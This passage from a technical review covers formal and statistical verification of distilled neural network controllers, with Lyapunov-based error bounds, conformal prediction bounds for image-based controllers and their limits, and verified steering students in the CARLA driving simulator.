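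1. **Imitation error.** Within each piece, the teacher's action is a single linear function, and the student is an ordinary ReLU network with 24 units. A mixed-integer program finds the largest difference between them. The largest over all pieces was 0.0000143.
2. **Action limit.** A similar program showed that the student's action never exceeds 0.9991 in size.

The solver found a proven optimum for each program over a region slightly larger than the one of interest. This verifies a uniform error bound exactly, which is possible because the teacher is also piecewise linear. Adding the difference between the weakened teacher and the real one gives a total error δ of at most 0.000905.

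For the closed loop, ‖A‖ is 1.618 and L_u is 1.118. If the student has the same Lipschitz constant as the teacher, 1.412, then L is about 3.2. After 20 steps, the upper bound on the distance from the general recursion is nearly six million, which is far too loose to be useful for a system that is coming to rest.

Li and You replace the distance between trajectories with the planned cost v(x), the total cost that the teacher's plan assigns to state x. Under the teacher, this cost falls by at least ‖x‖² at each step. They prove that an action error of δ can add back at most

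56.84·‖x‖·δ + 246.9·δ².

With δ = 0.000905, the fall outweighs the addition whenever the state is more than about 0.055 from the origin, so beyond that distance the feedback removes more error than the student introduces. A function that falls along every path in this way is called a Lyapunov function, and it can be used to prove stability even when ordinary distances temporarily grow.

Their theorem combines the constants more conservatively. It guarantees that the state ends up in a set around the origin that covers 1% of the starting region's area, with a radius between 0.51 and 0.77 depending on the direction. In 60 simulated runs from near the edge of the starting region, the state entered this set within nine steps and continued to the origin. The guaranteed radius is proportional to δ, whereas an earlier analysis gave a radius proportional to the square root of δ, a far looser bound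 when δ is small.

The same argument would work for a distilled neural controller if the engineer had a Lyapunov function for the teacher's closed loop. Model predictive control provides one as a by-product, but a teacher trained by reinforcement learning usually lacks one. Marzari and colleagues describe checking a learned Lyapunov function as a separate verification problem.

Size also limits the exact check. Li and You's second system has 12 states, and computing all the pieces of its teacher is impractical, so they measured the errors of two 77,187-parameter students on 300,000 test states instead. One student had the same error target everywhere. They scaled the other's inputs and outputs so that its permitted error was smaller near the origin and larger far from it. With the tightest target, the first student's runs came to rest about 0.0009 from the origin, and the second's about 0.00000035.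 Accuracy near the final state evidently matters more than uniform accuracy. However, the second student still exceeded its permitted error at 0.6% of the test states, so these test results don't amount to a proof.

### Image controllers and conformal bounds

If the teacher takes camera images as input, no formula links the system's state to that input, so a verifier cannot compute ε. In *Bridging Dimensions*, Geng, Baldauf and colleagues (2023) train students that use the physical state instead. For a pendulum, the teacher receives a 64 × 64-pixel image and the angular velocity, while the student receives only two physical quantities, the angle and the angular velocity.

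Geng and colleagues distilled convolutional ReLU networks into students with two layers of 20 units and sigmoid and tanh activations, the reverse of the activation change considered here. They trained the students with Fan and colleagues' rule for lowering imitation error and slope together. They then computed the students' reachable sets with POLAR, which encloses the networks and the dynamics in polynomials with error intervals. POLAR over-approximates the reachable sets, so the verification is sound but not exact.

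They estimate the gap between teacher and student by conformal prediction, a statistical method that makes no assumption about how the errors are distributed. For each small region of starting states, it works as follows:

1. Draw 60 random starts and run both the teacher and the student from each.
2. For each start, record the largest distance between the two states at any time during the run.
3. Sort the 60 distances and take the 58th smallest as the bound.

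A 61st random start is equally likely to take any of the 61 places in the ranking, so the chance that its distance is no larger than the 58th smallest is at least 58/61, or 95.1%. Geng and colleagues then enlarge the student's reachable set by this bound in every direction. If the enlarged set lies within the goal, they call the region safe. A second version bounds the difference between the actions instead and enlarges the student's actions at every step, as Xiang and Shao do.

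They tested both versions on three standard control tasks, with four students per task for the pendulum and the cart-pole and ten for the mountain car. To decide which small cells of starting states were really safe, they simulated the teacher from ten random starts in each. The first figure in each entry is the share of safe cells that the method verified, and the second is the share of verified cells that were safe:

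| Task | Sampling the teacher only | Enlarged states | Enlarged actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 65.6% / 99.98% | 79.4% / 99.9% | 40.5% / 99.97% |
| Mountain car | 46.9% / 99.2% | 72.1% / 97.9% | 26.6% / 100% |
| Cart-pole | 67.0% / 100% | 74.5% / 100% | 72.4% / 100% |

In these tests, enlarging the student's reachable set verified more cells on all three tasks than conformal prediction on the teacher alone. Using several students instead of one raised the share of cells verified for the pendulum from 46.6% to 79.4%.

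Enlarging the actions did worse throughout, and with a single student it verified only 6% of the pendulum's safe cells. Geng and colleagues attribute this to loose bounds on the actions. The closed loop may also explain it, because distances between trajectories already include the corrections that feedback makes, while enlarged actions allow the worst error at every step.

### From one random start to a whole reachable set

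Geng and colleagues' theorem is stronger than the conformal bound supports. The bound applies to one new random start. With at least 95% probability, the teacher's state stays within the bound of the student's, so the teacher's run from that start stays inside the enlarged set. Geng and colleagues conclude that, with 95% probability, the enlarged set contains the teacher's whole reachable set, which includes the runs from *every* start in the region. Their proof doesn't justify the step from one random start to all of them.

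A simple case shows that the step can fail. Suppose the student brings every start to 0. The teacher does exactly the same for 98% of starts but brings the other 2% to 1, so its reachable set at the end is {0, 1}. The bound is the 58th smallest of 60 distances, which is 0 unless at least three of the 60 starts fall among the 2%. That happens 12% of the time. When the bound is 0, the enlarged set contains 0 but not 1. The enlarged set therefore contains the reachable set with probability 12%, not the 95% that the theorem states.

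The high precision in the experiments is not enough to distinguish between the two statements, which differ only on rare failures inside a cell. The experiments count a cell as safe if ten simulated runs succeed. With a 2% failure rate, all ten runs succeed 82% of the time. The test can detect cells where many starts fail, but it will usually miss failures this rare.

The pendulum has 64 regions, each with its own 95% bound, but the theorems for several students also claim 95% for all regions together. If the regions are independent and each bound has exactly a 95% chance of covering a new start in its region, the chance that all 64 do is under 4%. With the usual correction, each region would need at least 1,279 runs instead of 60 to reach 95% for all of them together. A weaker claim about one start drawn at random from all the regions needs no correction, because the average of the regional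 probabilities is still at least 95%.

That weaker claim is a reasonable basis for estimating how often a system will fail, but only if its starting states are drawn at random from the same distribution as the sample. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that sampling weakens the exhaustive guarantee of formal verification, and suggest that using a solver to compare the networks might eventually restore it.

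### Students that steer a simulated car

Ghalan and colleagues avoid the question of transfer altogether, because the student itself drives. In their experiments with CARLA, a driving simulator, a large ReLU teacher with about 107,000 units serves only as a source of training data. They trained one teacher for a highway and one for an urban main road, and distilled two students from each. Both teacher and student training used DAgger. One student of each pair saw only clear weather, and the other also saw fog, night and low sun:

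| Road | Training conditions | ReLUs in the student |
|---|---|---|
| Highway | Clear only | 5,152 |
| Highway | All four | 15,456 |
| Urban road | Clear only | 50,944 |
| Urban road | All four | 101,888 |

The largest student is only 5% smaller than its teacher, so distillation saved very little there.

The verification region is unusual. At each of a series of positions along the route, they rendered one image in clear weather and one in, say, fog, and considered every blend of the two:

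x(s) = clear + s·(fog − clear), with s between 0 and 1.

This region has one dimension, although the image has thousands of pixels. They cut the range of s into 16 parts and bounded the steering on each part with CROWN, which is not exact. On such a narrow region, finer cuts improved the bounds more than a more elaborate bounding method did.

In a simple model of the car's motion, a constant steering error Δ moves a car with speed v and wheelbase ℓ sideways by about v²T²Δ/(2ℓ) in T seconds. The car has 0.67 metres to spare on each side of its lane, so with T = 1.85 seconds, the largest tolerable error is 1.2% of the maximum steering angle. A student passes if the bound on its average steering error along the route stays below this limit, even if the strength of the disturbance varies by position.

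The constant T takes the place of the whole closed loop and represents how long an error persists before the car corrects it or leaves the lane. Ghalan and colleagues fitted T to the highway drives, so agreement on the highway is partly a result of the fit. They used the same value for the urban road, which is therefore the fairer test.

They compared the verdicts with simulated drives in 16 cases. The four clear-weather cases are uninformative because the method measures errors relative to the clear image. In the other 12, the verdict matched the drive in all six highway cases and four of the six urban ones. No student that passed verification left its lane, although one used the entire margin, to the precision reported.

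The two mismatches are students that drove safely in fog and at night but did not pass verification. Ghalan and colleagues found patterns of fog and darkness that vary from one position to the next and push the average error about 20% over the limit, so loose bounds did not cause the failures. The simulator applies fog or darkness at a single strength along the whole road, so no test drive could have produced these patterns.

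Two of the four matches on the urban road are weaker than they look. The student trained in clear weather left its lane in fog and in low sun. It was driven only at full strength, where its average steering error was 69% of the limit in fog and 37% in low sun. It failed verification because the error reached 101% and 187% at intermediate strengths. Ghalan and colleagues present this as a failure hidden between the test cases, but they had not yet driven the intermediate strengths, and the car left its lane at full strength, where it met their criterion. The criterion evidently doesn't account for something about how errors develop on that road.

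One likely gap is that the proof covers only images from fixed positions along the route, not those the camera takes once the car drifts. The result combines a proof about single steering decisions with a fitted model of the closed loop.

The urban students were also fragile. Ghalan and colleagues distilled 16 more for all four conditions, using two widths and eight random starting points, and drove them for 83 laps against a stricter standard, which none of them met.
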